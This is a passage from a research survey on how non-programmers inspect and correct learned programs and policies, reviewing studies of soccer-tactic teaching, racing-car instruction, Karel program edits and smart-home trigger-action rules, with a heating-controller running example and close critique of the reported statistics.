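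Another way to avoid the problem is to give people controls instead of asking them to describe what they want. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 18 people, mostly data journalists, write programs for interactive maps. When participants could use either menus and sliders or written requests, they made only 6% of their changes in writing. They found it easier to recognise the right control than to think of the right words, and mostly used writing for repetitive changes or when they couldn't find a control. All 18 had at least some programming background. Controls also cover only the changes a designer thought of, so a thermostat whose only control is a temperature slider can't be set to turn the heating off at eleven.

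### Does the description match the program?

Someone who can't read code has to trust a description of the program. If the description is inaccurate, she may miss real faults or try to correct ones that don't exist.

SQLucid and Liu and colleagues' system both use fixed rules to produce their descriptions. Each type of instruction has its own wording, so the same code always gives the same text. If the rules are correct, the description can't leave out a condition or invent one. However, someone has to write rules for every instruction the program might contain. In Liu and colleagues' study, the system had no description for 13 of 159 requests, though the user could see that it was missing.

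Even an accurate translation can mislead. For example, Python counts the items in a list from zero, so its "item 1" is the second one. Liu and colleagues added a rule that changes the number before the user sees it and changes it back afterwards.

*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to summarise code, because language models can describe almost any code, while rule-based systems such as SQLucid work only in narrow areas. A developer who asks for a change first sees it marked in the summary, with additions in green and deletions in red, and can correct the wording before the system changes the code. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching lines of code. But the same model writes the summary and chooses the lines, so a highlight doesn't prove that the summary is right. The 20 people who tested the system were developers and could check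 the code themselves, which the resident can't do.

There is less evidence on how often descriptions and programs disagree. For language models, the closest measurement so far is Bashir and colleagues' LINT score, but a low score could come from a poor description or a mistake in rebuilding the program. The Pong program whose comment and code give different numbers of time steps is a clearer mismatch.

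A mismatch can also arise when the system turns a description back into code, even if fixed rules produced the description and it is correct. Liu and colleagues fed their rule-made descriptions, unchanged, to Codex, the model that had written the original programs. The new program gave the same result only about 85% of the time, so a user who resubmitted a description without editing it would have received a different answer in about one case in seven. In SQLucid, the model that turns an edited step back into SQL produced exactly the expected code 90.6% of the time. Both systems used models that are now several years old, and newer ones may do better.

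A replay avoids this problem because the computer produces it by running the program itself, so people can use it to check a description one step at a time. If the resident reads "below 5 degrees, heat", she could run the program on an imaginary night at 3 degrees and see whether the heating comes on.

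## How well do people correct learned programs in practice?

Three experiments measured whether correcting a learned policy made it do more of what the person wanted. In one, soccer players taught tactics to an avatar and then corrected it verbally. In another, people taught a simulated car to race by driving it and giving instructions. In the third, people edited Karel programs by hand. Improvements were reported in all three, but only the people in the third experiment changed the text of a program themselves, and they already knew how to program.

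### Teaching a soccer tactic by acting it out

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns a tactic from a player who acts it out and explains it aloud. The player runs around a lawn wearing a headset that adds virtual teammates, opponents and a ball, and uses buttons on a hand-held controller to pass and shoot. The system records video, actions and speech, and lines them up by time. A model that can process both images and text then writes a program from these recordings.

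In their main example, a player draws a defender to one side of the field to make room for a teammate. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
say "Go to one side and draw the defender away."
move to a suitable place
say "Wait for the ball."
wait until you have the ball
say "See whether you can pass or shoot."
wait until the way to the teammate or to the goal is clear
if the way to the teammate is clear:
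    say "Pass back."
    pass to the teammate
otherwise:
    say "Shoot."
    shoot
```

This is a finite-state machine written as text, in which each action is a state. It combines the player's two demonstrations of the tactic, one with a pass and one with a shot. A state can contain a smaller machine. For example, "move" can stop halfway if the situation changes, which matters in soccer because the other players keep moving.

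The "suitable place" isn't a fixed spot. The program gives every point on the field a score for each condition and combines the scores. It multiplies them for "and", adds them for "or", and subtracts a score from 1 for "not". Here the rule is

```
score = clear passing line × (left of defender + right of defender)
```

Suppose a point to the left of the defender scores 0.9 for the passing line, 0.8 for "left" and 0 for "right", giving a combined score of 0.72. A point behind the defender might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, giving 0.06. The program then picks a point at random in proportion to the combined scores, so the first point is 12 times as likely to be picked as the second. The avatar runs to a slightly different place each time.

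The model often missed conditions that a player showed but didn't mention. One player said to move to the side of the field, and also stayed close to the teammate with the ball while demonstrating the move. The program included only the condition about the side of the field, so the avatar could end up near the goal, far from the teammate.

The spoken lines are part of the program. When the avatar reaches one, the simulation pauses and a synthetic voice reads it out, so the player hears a reason for each action just before it happens. If the player complains right after "Wait for the ball", the model can also use that line to identify which part of the program she wants corrected. But the model generated these lines, and like comments in code, they may not match the conditions next to them.

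Players could correct the program in two ways without seeing any code. A laptop showed the program as a diagram, where they could click on a box or an arrow for an explanation, highlight it and say what was wrong. They could also watch a narrated replay, pause it, mark a spot on the field and comment. The model then received the comments and the old program, with instructions to change only the parts they concerned.

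### What the players' corrections achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the system with 20 players from a university's soccer teams. They describe the players as non-programmers, but it is unclear how strictly they applied the term, because the entry requirements they list are about soccer and health, and their table of participants gives league, coaching experience and gender.

Each player had an hour and taught one of three tactics. Before teaching, players saw the scoring sheet they would later use, so they knew what to cover. They gave two demonstrations and could then correct the program once after seeing the diagram and once after watching replays. Sixteen players made one correction, three made two, and one made none.

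The players scored the programs themselves on two measures. For correctness, they watched three runs and gave each item on the sheet, such as passing to a teammate, 0, 1 or 2 points. For completeness, they drew their own diagram of the tactic and compared it with the system's:

```
completeness = (boxes and arrows that appear in both diagrams)
             / (boxes and arrows in the player's diagram)
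```

| | Average before correction | Average change | Players included in the change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 76.6% | +16.7 points | 12 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 70.3% | +6.9 points | 18 | 0.10 |

The gain in completeness is significant, but the gain in correctness is not. The 16.7-point gain is an average over only 12 of the 20 players, so it can't be added to 76.6. Kim and colleagues explain that they left out one player whose program was already perfect, but that doesn't account for the other seven. If the eight missing players' scores stayed the same, the average gain over all 20 is about 10 points.

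The evidence is also weaker than a p-value of 0.03 suggests, because Kim and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for corrections making programs worse, would double the value to about 0.06. Some programs must have become less complete, because the changes in completeness had a mean of 16.7 points, a median of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 36.5, a spread too wide for every change to have been zero or positive.

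The completeness measure has two other weaknesses. Players drew their own diagrams after seeing the system's diagrams from before and after the correction, so they may have copied parts of them. The measure also ignores anything extra in the system's diagram, so a program with all the right branches and ten unnecessary ones would score 100%. Five of the 20 players said the diagrams became hard to follow as they grew, often because of redundant boxes and arrows.

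Players rated the corrected programs as better but far from finished. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the diagram matched what they meant rose from 4.7 to 5.4. Their agreement that the diagram and replays were accurate enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5 to 4.6, just above the midpoint.

### Why seven players made no progress

Seven of the 20 players improved neither score. Eighteen players said the system was easy to correct, including at least five of those seven. Kim and colleagues identify three causes for the lack of improvement, and at least one program had more than one of them.

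Four of the seven programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true. The program above could too, because the avatar stands still with the ball for as long as defenders block the way to both the teammate and the goal. A player watching the replay could see that the avatar had stopped, but the system didn't show which condition it was waiting for. A replay that displayed each condition as true or false would have helped.

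Two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, but the language only had a command for taking the most direct path. No explanation from the players, however clear, could correct this until somebody added a command for running in a curve.

In the other two cases, the model did not use what the player had said earlier. To save time, the system left out the original demonstration videos when it repaired a program after a replay. The players assumed the system still had the videos, and the model deleted branches they wanted to keep. One player finished a comment with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short. The system ran on a small OpenAI model from 2025. A stronger model might avoid such misunderstandings, but it would still have no command for a curved run.

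The quality of the teaching also seems to have mattered. Of the ten players whose first programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described more than one way the play could go. Of the other ten, three gave no reasons and four described only one outcome. Kim and colleagues noticed this pattern after they had the scores, so it needs a separate test. It is plausible, because several programs can match the same examples and an explanation can help to choose between them. A resident who says "heat below 5 degrees so that the pipes don't freeze" rules out more wrong programs than one who just turns the heating on during a cold night.

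The experiment had no comparison system, so it can't show how much the players' comments contributed. The model's second version of each program might have improved on an unusually bad first attempt even without comments. A stricter test would also have the model revise each program without comments, and have other people score the versions without knowing which was which.

Newer studies of robot programming include comparisons. In *SkillComposer* (2026), novices used both the full system and an ordinary coding model through the same interface, in an order that varied between participants. *RoboCritics* (2026) compared people who received automatic warnings about their robot programs, for example about collisions, with people who didn't. Software rather than the participants scored those programs, but it used the same kinds of checks that had produced the warnings.

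Kim and colleagues also adapted their system to a factory, where a robot brings boxes to a worker for packing. All three people who taught it ended up with a program that did what they wanted. This shows that the method can work outside soccer, but three people are too few to estimate how often it works.

### Teaching a car with instructions and driving

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) used a comparison group in *InterPReT*. Their system learns to drive a simulated racing car from a person who drives it with a gamepad and gives instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turns the instructions into a program, which they call a structured policy, that specifies which quantities affect which others. Training then adjusts the numbers in the program to match the person's driving.

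A very simple structured policy keeps the car at a steady speed:

```
gas = 0.01 × (60 − current speed)
```

At a speed of 40, this gives 0.2, a fifth of full power. The language model writes the formula and suggests starting values for the numbers, which training then adjusts. If the person usually drives at 70, the 60 will move towards 70.

Because the model connects only quantities that should affect each other, the policy is less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns from the demonstrations. In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, Zhu (2026) gives the example of opening a door, where the right movement depends on the handle and on which way the door opens, but not on the door's colour. A structured policy can leave the colour out, while an ordinary network has to learn from examples that colour doesn't matter.

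After each round of training, the person can watch the car drive from any starting point and read a summary of its strategy in English. They can then add or remove instructions and demonstrations and train again. The summary comes from a plan that the language model writes before the code, so its numbers may differ from those in the trained code.

One participant read in the summary that the car aimed for a speed of 25 near a sharp corner, marked "border=1", and 85 elsewhere. The participant then asked for maximum speed where the corner was not sharp, adding "border<0.4", and the next program contained that exact test. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way for people without coding experience to control a policy's structure directly.

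However, *border* can only be 0 or 1, so the test would work the same with 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.4. The participant seems to have thought *border* measured how sharp a corner was. Changing 0.4 to 0.6 to let the car speed through slightly sharper corners would have had no effect. The summary gave the participant the name *border* but not enough information about what it meant.

### What the racing comparison found

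Thirty-four people took part, in two groups of 17. Twenty-nine had little or no experience in developing AI algorithms, though some may have known how to code. One group used the full system. The other could only give demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network with almost 5,000 weights. Everyone taught the car on a single track, tested it as often as they liked and stopped when they were satisfied. They could earn a bonus of up to five dollars, depending on how fast the car drove.

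Zhu and colleagues then tested the finished policies under four conditions. On the training track with a normal start, the average speeds were 51.5 for the full system and 49.6 for the network. The table shows how much faster the full system's policies were:

| Test | Average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, normal start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
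| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random errors in the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The first interval was calculated from the two groups' averages and standard deviations, and Zhu and colleagues report the others. The results support their claim that the structured policies perform better in unfamiliar conditions. The claim that both groups did equally well under normal conditions has weaker support, because the test counts the groups as equivalent if they differ by less than 9, which is more than the advantage of 8.1 on new tracks. The full system may have been better on the training track too, but the study was too small to tell.

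The full system also needed less driving. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 5,455 demonstrations per person, against 9,699 for the network. These are probably recorded time steps; they can't be laps, because a whole session lasted about half an hour. At the simulator's 25 steps per second, the averages correspond to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The sessions were no shorter, averaging 36 minutes with the full system and 28 with the network, though this difference was not significant. People who gave instructions had to wait three to seven minutes each time the language model wrote a new program.

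The network may have done worse in new conditions because it copied the demonstrations too closely. In training, its average squared difference from the participants' driving was about 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for the structured policies. It probably copied even the wobbles and late turns that people made on that one track. The structured policies had less freedom to copy such details, and the same kind of restriction may have helped Verma and colleagues' racing programs.

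### Separating the instructions from the program

Only one of the two groups had a language model's knowledge of driving, the participants' instructions, a program with few connections, and a written summary. The main comparison therefore shows that the combination helps, but not which parts are responsible.

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of the system's parts by training two other kinds of policy on the first group's data. In one, the language model wrote the program without the instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to calculate useful inputs, such as the distance to the edge of the track, and an ordinary network chose the actions. Both were slower than the full system in all the tests. This suggests that the instructions improve on what the language model can write without them, and that choosing good inputs isn't enough.

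But the data were collected in a way that favoured the full system. Participants chose their demonstrations and instructions while watching the full system's policies drive, and stopped when those policies drove well. If they had watched one of the alternatives instead, they could have seen its mistakes and given it different examples. A fairer test would have a separate group of participants teach each version.

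An imbalance between the groups probably had the opposite effect and helped the network. Four people in the network group played video games daily or every other day, and nobody in the other group did. Experienced players are likely to give better demonstrations.

The most relevant result for correction is that people using the full system improved their policies from round to round. Speed on the training track rose by an average of 1.2 with each new policy a person trained (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). However, each round could add instructions, demonstrations or both, so some of the gain may have come from the demonstrations, or from participants driving better with practice. It is also unclear whether the network group improved at a similar rate.

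Whenever the person adds an instruction, the language model rewrites the structure from the whole list, so an instruction about corners may also change how the car drives on a straight road. Instructions also can't make a policy better than its demonstrations. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, training treats that slow speed as fast. A heating controller that worked this way would keep the house at 17 degrees if the resident asked for a warm house but her log showed 17. She would have to record new examples at a higher temperature, even though the program contains a number she could change directly.

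Most participants also couldn't tell how well their policies would do on new tracks. Their average ratings of expected performance were 4.5 for the full system and 3.9 for the network, and the difference was not significant.

### Editing the program directly

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, LEAPS, which searches for Karel programs using only rewards, found imperfect programs for three tasks. Three people then tried to improve the programs by editing their text directly. They had programming experience but had never seen this language or these tasks.

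They had half an hour for each program, including time to learn the language. The editor showed replays of the current version, its score and the best score so far, so they could see immediately whether a change helped. They first tried to improve the program with up to five edits, then tried again with at most three. Adding, removing or replacing one action, loop or condition counted as one edit.

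| Task | Original score | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 (+10.5%) | 1.00 (+16.3%) |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 (+200%) | 0.92 (+268%) |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 (+80.9%) | 0.89 (+89.4%) |

Trivedi and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. These figures depend heavily on FourCorner, where the original score was so low that a gain of 0.50 counts as 200%. In Harvester, a gain of 0.38 counts as only 81%. Without FourCorner, the average improvement with three edits is 46%. Averaging the scores before calculating the improvement gives a rise from 0.53 to 0.85, or 61%, which is still a large gain for three edits.

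The average for FourCorner also hides the fact that one of the three people apparently didn't improve the program at all with three edits. The robot has to put a marker in each of four corners, so scores should come in steps of 0.25. With three people, the average of 0.75 and the reported standard deviation of 0.35 after three edits fit only two perfect scores and one of 0.25. After five edits, the figures fit two perfect scores and one of 0.75.

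People may also have done better with three edits because of the order of the attempts. Before they were limited to three, they had already worked on the same program and seen which changes raised the score.

### The FourCorner program before and after

The original FourCorner program has no loops or conditions:

```
turn right
turn right
move
turn right    (more than twenty times in a row)
put down a marker
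turn right
turn right
```

Besides the pointless turns, a reader can see that the robot moves only once and puts down only one marker, so it can't fill four corners.

One participant reached a perfect score with three edits, by replacing one of the turns with a loop and adding a second loop and a move:

```
turn right
turn right
move
turn right    (still more than twenty times)
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
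        move
    put down a marker
    turn right
turn right
```

The robot now walks along each side of the grid and puts a marker in each corner. The old instructions to put down a marker and turn right are still there, but the outer loop runs them four times. Because the program is editable, the person could change the whole behaviour with a few new words and reuse the parts that already worked.

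The edited program scores perfectly but still has its useless turns, so it is no easier to read than the original. Participants had good reason to leave the turns alone, because deleting each one would have counted as an edit.

The number 9 is a more serious problem because it works only for the grid size used in the experiment. On a grid 100 cells wide, the robot would stop long before it reached the next corner. Writing "while the way in front is clear" instead of "repeat 9 times" would have taken the same number of edits and worked on a grid of any size. The editor's score didn't measure this difference because it came from grids of one size.

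A live score also makes correction much easier than it would be at home. Participants could try a change and watch the score without first working out what was wrong. Carvalho and colleagues later reached 1.00 on all three tasks with hill climbing, which automates this trial and error. But hill climbing could test far more programs than a person can in half an hour, so the participants' understanding probably saved them many attempts. Hiding the score, or recording how many versions each person tried, would have shown more about that understanding.

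### Who took part and what they could change

| | Soccer | Racing | Karel |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 players, described as non-programmers | 34 people, 29 with little or no experience in developing AI | 3 people with programming experience |
| Origin of the policy | taught by the participant | taught by the participant | found by LEAPS |
| What they saw | diagram and narrated replays | test drives and, in one group, an English summary | code, replays and live score |
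| What they could change | anything they could describe, within the available commands | demonstrations and, in one group, instructions | up to five statements |
| Who changed the policy | a language model | training and, in one group, a language model | the participant |
| Who scored the result | the participant | the simulator | the simulator |

The people with the least coding experience had the least direct control over the programs. The soccer players and the half of the drivers who could give instructions described what they wanted, and a model edited the program. A correction could fail because the person had misunderstood the program, the model had turned the request into the wrong edit, or the programming language lacked the right command. The Karel participants edited the programs themselves, so a failed edit was their own mistake, but their results are weak evidence about people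 who can't code.

The tasks also differed. The soccer players and drivers corrected policies they had taught less than an hour before, so they remembered what each part was meant to do. The Karel participants had to make sense of a program they hadn't taught, which is harder and closer to what happens when a policy has been running for months. The format may matter as well, as it did in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study, but nobody in that study had to correct anything.

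Like the soccer players, the resident with the heating controller can't code, and like the Karel participants, she would have to find the fault in a program. The system would have learned that program from her log, perhaps a year earlier, and she might want to change just one number in it. To test whether people like her can do this, researchers would have to recruit people who can't code, give them a faulty program they hadn't taught, and let them change a rule or a number directly. None of these three experiments did all of this.

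## How can a user tell that a correction worked, and will it last?

Suppose the resident finds her house too warm and lowers the threshold from 20 degrees to 18. Her program now heats when the temperature is below 5, or when someone is home and it is below 18. She can see the new number, but not what else the change affects or whether the number will still be 18 next winter.

### Comparing what two programs do

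Comparing the two programs' text would show her only the edited number. A behavioural comparison runs both programs on the same situations and lists those where they act differently. With whole-degree readings from 0 to 40, the programs differ in two of the 82 possible situations, when someone is home and it is 18 or 19 degrees.

The computer doesn't have to try all 82, because these programs treat every temperature between two thresholds alike:

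| Temperature | Nobody home, both programs | Someone home, old program | Someone home, new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | heat | heat | heat |
| 5 to 17 | off | heat | heat |
| 18 or 19 | off | heat | off |
| 20 or more | off | off | off |

This leaves eight combinations to check, and only one has changed. But that change matters a great deal, because the old program kept the house at around 20 degrees on winter evenings and the new one will let it cool to around 18. She would need a simulated evening as well as the list to see this.

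For larger programs, the list can become long or hard to compute. Each yes-or-no reading doubles the number of situations, so twenty such readings give more than a million. If the program has a memory, its current mode is also part of the situation. With weighted conditions, like those in Hu and colleagues' factory schedules, each threshold depends on the other readings, so a short list of ranges can't describe the difference. Python programs generally have to be compared on a sample of situations, as in Chan and Cotterell's system.

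The method has worked well for smart-home rules, which are usually small. Many services let people automate their homes with trigger-action rules of the form "IF something happens WHILE a condition holds, THEN do something". *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that compares sets of these rules. It leaves out devices that no rule mentions and merges situations that differ only in irrelevant details. In the paper's largest example, which had seven yes-or-no readings and therefore 128 states, the tool took eight seconds to find 19 situations where the programs differed.

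In their main example, Alice wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep or it is night. Two of the rule sets she considers differ in the wording of two rules but always do the same thing. A text comparison would highlight both rules, while the behavioural comparison reports no difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested five ways of presenting rule sets with 107 people. Each person used one of them in six tasks to decide which rule sets met a stated goal. Some saw only the rules, and others saw them side by side with the textual differences marked. Another group answered questions about situations where the rule sets differed, such as what should happen if someone unlocks the door while Alice is asleep during the day. The tool then showed how often each rule set matched their answers.

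On all three tasks that compared a few long, complicated programs, the group with questions did better than the group that saw only the rules, but it did no better on short programs. Participants were about equally confident whichever format they had, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The tasks were hard even with these tools, and the average across all groups was 2.9 right answers out of six. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks to show the strengths of each format, and 56% of participants had some technical background.

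### Rerunning old examples and proving a property

Another check is to rerun the examples in the log and see whether the new program still matches them. A mismatch can mean that the correction worked. If last winter's log has the entry "home, 19 degrees, on" and the resident has since changed her mind, the corrected program should give a different result. The system can't distinguish an outdated example from a new fault, so it has to ask her or drop the entries that her correction contradicts.

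Old examples also test only the situations they contain. Suppose she asks a language model to make the house cooler, and it rewrites the whole program and drops the frost rule. If the log has no freezing night in an empty house, every test will pass.

A proof can cover that night without an example of it. The property to prove is "whenever the temperature is below 5, heat". A solver looks for a situation that breaks it, one in which the first part is true and the program doesn't heat:

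```
temperature < 5
and not (temperature < 5 or (someone is home and temperature < 18))
```

The second line requires a temperature of at least 5, which contradicts the first. No such situation exists, so the property holds for every possible reading. Without the frost rule, the condition becomes

```
temperature < 5
and not (someone is home and temperature < 18)
```

Now the solver finds a solution, such as an empty house at 4 degrees. This is a counterexample, and the resident can understand it without knowing any logic.

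The proof shows that the program will call for heat when the temperature is below 5 degrees, but whether the pipes freeze also depends on the boiler and the insulation. Proving that they won't freeze would require a model of the house, much as Bastani and colleagues needed a simplified model of the physics for their cart-pole proof.

Someone also has to state the property. A manufacturer could supply the properties that almost every household wants, such as frost protection. For personal ones, the system can offer sentences with blanks that users fill in from menus.

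### Turning properties into rules

*AutoTap*, a 2019 system by Zhang, He and colleagues, uses such sentences to check a set of rules and to repair it. To find out what people would want to say, the researchers asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten statements each about how their homes should always or never behave. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven templates, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]".

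Take the property that the window should never be open while it is raining. AutoTap builds a map of all the states the window and the weather can be in, with an arrow for each event that leads from one state to another. It then finds every arrow that leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. There are two here, because it can start to rain while the window is open, or someone can open the window in the rain. AutoTap writes a rule for each:

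```
IF rain starts WHILE the window is open, THEN shut the window
IF the window opens WHILE rain is falling, THEN shut the window
```

The correction leaves all the other arrows unchanged, so the window can still open in dry weather. A rule that kept it shut all year would also satisfy the property.

People often forget one of the two rules when they write them by hand. In a second study, 78 people each worked on seven of 14 tasks, using either ordinary rules or AutoTap's properties. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting caught in the curtain cord when the curtains were open. Under 5% of those using ordinary rules wrote both rules the task needed, while more than 55% of those using properties solved it with the single statement required. A common mistake was to choose "should always occur together" for the vacuum cleaner and the open curtains, which would start the vacuum cleaner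 whenever someone opened the curtains.

The share of right answers was higher with properties on all 14 tasks, and significantly higher on five. The tasks came partly from the statements in the first study, so they probably favour behaviour that is easy to express as a property.

AutoTap can also repair rules that break a property. Zhang, He and colleagues damaged correct programs in 25 ways, for instance by deleting a rule or changing an action, and AutoTap made 23 of them satisfy the property again. Only 13 of those repairs restored the original program; the other ten satisfied the property in a different way. Similarly, the heating program could pass the frost test after losing the rule that warms the house in the evening. A behavioural comparison would reveal that loss, so the two checks work best together.

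### Why people get simple rules wrong

Trigger-action rules are harder than they look because users can mistake an event, which happens at one moment, for a state, which lasts. Consider the rule "IF the temperature falls below 18 WHILE someone is home, THEN turn on the heating". If the resident comes home to a house that is already at 15 degrees, the heating stays off, because the temperature fell below 18 while she was out. She needs a second rule that triggers when she arrives.

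Ur and colleagues found in 2014 that novices could write trigger-action rules successfully, but later studies with harder tasks found many errors. For example, Brackenbury and colleagues reported in 2019 that some people expect an action to undo itself. Someone with that expectation might write a rule that turns the heating on when she arrives and assume it will go off when she leaves. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) examined how people understand different kinds of trigger, and *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still described confusion about events as common among non-programmers.

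Correcting somebody else's rules can be harder still. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 30 people spend 84 hours in total finding and fixing faults in a simulated smart home. Of the ten who worked without special tools, at most two found a completely correct solution on each of four tasks. Five solved the fifth and easiest task, which only required changing the time a light came on.

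Without tools, participants misunderstood the parts of a rule in 21 of 50 sessions, and they failed the task in all 21. Others misunderstood how rules interact. In one task, a window blind sometimes opened at night because a rule opened it whenever the room got dark. Some participants added a rule to close the blind at ten o'clock, but the new rule closes it only once, and the old rule can open it again a minute later.

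Programming experience helped at most a little and could be a hindrance. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on a garage door task because they wanted to write a loop, which the rule language doesn't have. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something would have been enough.

### Tools for finding and testing a fix

The other 20 participants in that experiment had help from one of two tools. With the first, they marked moments in the home's history when something should or shouldn't have happened. A solver then looked for changes to the rules, such as adding a condition or deleting a rule, that would have prevented the problem. The tool ranked these changes by

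```
score = marked mistakes fixed
      − other past actions cancelled
      − 0.25 × other actions added
```

Smallest-change repair, as Holtz and colleagues used it, keeps a program's numbers close to their old values. This score instead keeps the program's behaviour close to what it was before, which makes more sense to someone who has never seen the numbers.

People who marked mistakes did significantly better than those without tools on three of the five tasks. The second tool inferred mistakes from people's actions. If someone closed a blind within a minute of its opening, the tool assumed that it shouldn't have opened. Using this tool took less effort, but it helped significantly on only one task. It couldn't help much when people discovered a problem hours later, such as a gate that had stood open all night.

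Participants with the tools still had to judge the proposed fixes, and in 10 of the 100 sessions they rejected every correct change they were offered. One thought that an extra condition would make a rule run more often, when it made the rule run less often. Participants could also see what each change would have done in the recorded history, but they did so in only 9 of the 100 sessions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the comparison was the main screen. A check may therefore be more useful as a step that everyone goes through than as an option, though no experiment here tested this directly.

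A replay of old records can also leave out conditions that the new program will create. The resident's log comes from a winter when the old program kept the house near 20 degrees, so it has few readings at 17 or 18, where the new program will keep the house in the evenings. She would need a simulation to see how the program behaves at those temperatures.

She may also want to ask why something happened. The Whyline, which Amy Ko and Brad Myers designed in 2004 for the programming language Alice, answers questions about why a program did or didn't do something. With a list of rules, the answer is easy to compute. If she asks why the heating stayed off at seven o'clock, the system can reply that someone was home but the temperature was 18, and the rule requires a temperature below 18. An answer like this might have helped the soccer players whose avatars got stuck.

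EUDebug, a tool presented in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019), warns users about possible problems in a set of rules and lets them step through a simulation of what would happen. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped them find and understand problems. There is still little evidence about which kinds of help work best. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have built many tools to detect faulty rules but have seldom studied how usable their different designs are.

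### What happens when learning resumes

A correction can work and then disappear the next time the system learns. Suppose the heating controller refits its threshold every month to match as many log entries as possible. Last winter's log has thirty entries in which the resident turned the heating on at 19 degrees. She lowers the threshold from 20 to 18, is satisfied, and leaves the controls alone, so the log gains no new entries. At the end of the month, a threshold of 20 still fits all thirty entries and 18 fits none, so the controller goes back to 20.

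One remedy is to add the correction to the log as an example, but a single example would be outvoted thirty to one. The controller could give it more weight:

```
cost(k) = log entries that k gets wrong + w × corrections that k breaks
```

With one correction, 18 has a penalty of 30 and 20 has a penalty of w, so the correction survives only if w is more than 30. With a larger log, w would have to be larger. A firm constraint avoids this problem because it limits the controller to programs that leave the heating off when someone is home and it is 18 or 19 degrees.

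A correction can be undone if the constraint protects only the program's text and not its behaviour. If the controller only locks the number 18, it could later learn a new rule, such as "if it is after six, someone is home and temperature < 20, heat", and put it at the top of the list. The house would then be as warm in the evenings as it was before the correction, even though the locked number was still there. A constraint on behaviour would prevent this.

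A firm constraint can also remain in force after the resident's wishes change. If she has a baby next year and starts turning the heating on at 19 degrees, the controller shouldn't ignore her because of an old correction. It could ask her whether the correction still applies if her choices repeatedly conflict with it.

Preserving an edit is harder when a neural network does the further learning. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, proposed a cycle of four steps:

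1. Turn the network's policy into a program.
2. Repair the program, by hand or automatically.
3. Train a network to imitate the repaired program.
4. Continue training that network with rewards, then start again.

They tried the later steps on cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, using decision trees of the kind that VIPER produces. They started with a tree that performed badly and edited it by hand. One edit made the cart move in the direction in which the pole was leaning. The table shows the average reward at each stage, out of a maximum of 200:

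| Tree | The tree itself | Network that imitates it | After 25 rounds of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 11 | 39 |
| Partly repaired | 104 | 66 | 79 |
| Fully repaired | 200 | 185 | 177 |

The repairs gave the network a much better start. Bhupatiraju and colleagues report that training from the original tree took about ten times as long to approach the best reward. But the network did not match the fully repaired tree at any stage in the table, and its reward fell slightly during further training, though that drop may be temporary or due to chance. The researchers did not turn the trained network back into a program, so we can't tell from the rewards whether it still followed the rule about the leaning pole.

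Cart-pole is also an easy test of whether an edit lasts, because moving the cart under the pole earns more reward, so further training does not work against the edit. The resident's correction may conflict with the reward. If her controller earns a point for every hour at 20 degrees, further training will push the temperature back up, however well the network first imitated her program. Nothing in the proposed training step prevents this. The cycle could repair the fault again on the next round, but the house would be too warm in the meantime. To make the correction last, someone would have to change the reward as well, or check every new version against her constraint before it controls the heating.

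Some later systems store a person's corrections outside the policy and can reapply them. Zhu and colleagues' driving system keeps a list of instructions, and ARCHITECT keeps saved skills. The ARCHITECT study tested whether advice carries over to a new task, which is a different question from whether an edit survives months of new data. The *Kintsugi* system's protected set of solved cases comes closer to a constraint. For the resident, this set could contain "home, 18 degrees, off" and "home, 19 degrees, off". A behavioural comparison after each month's learning would also show her any other changes, including ones she had not thought to protect against.

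## Which kinds of behaviour can be written as small programs?

The resident's frost rule is easy to write and check because it depends on one number, which a thermometer supplies. Suppose she also wants the nursery warmer whenever her baby is in the cot. The rule is still one line, "if the baby is in the cot and temperature < 21, heat". But the controller can only detect the baby through a camera above the cot, and nobody knows how to write a short program that tells whether a picture shows a baby. A behaviour fits in a small program when a few named tests and commands are enough to describe it and something can carry them out reliably.

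### What resists a short program

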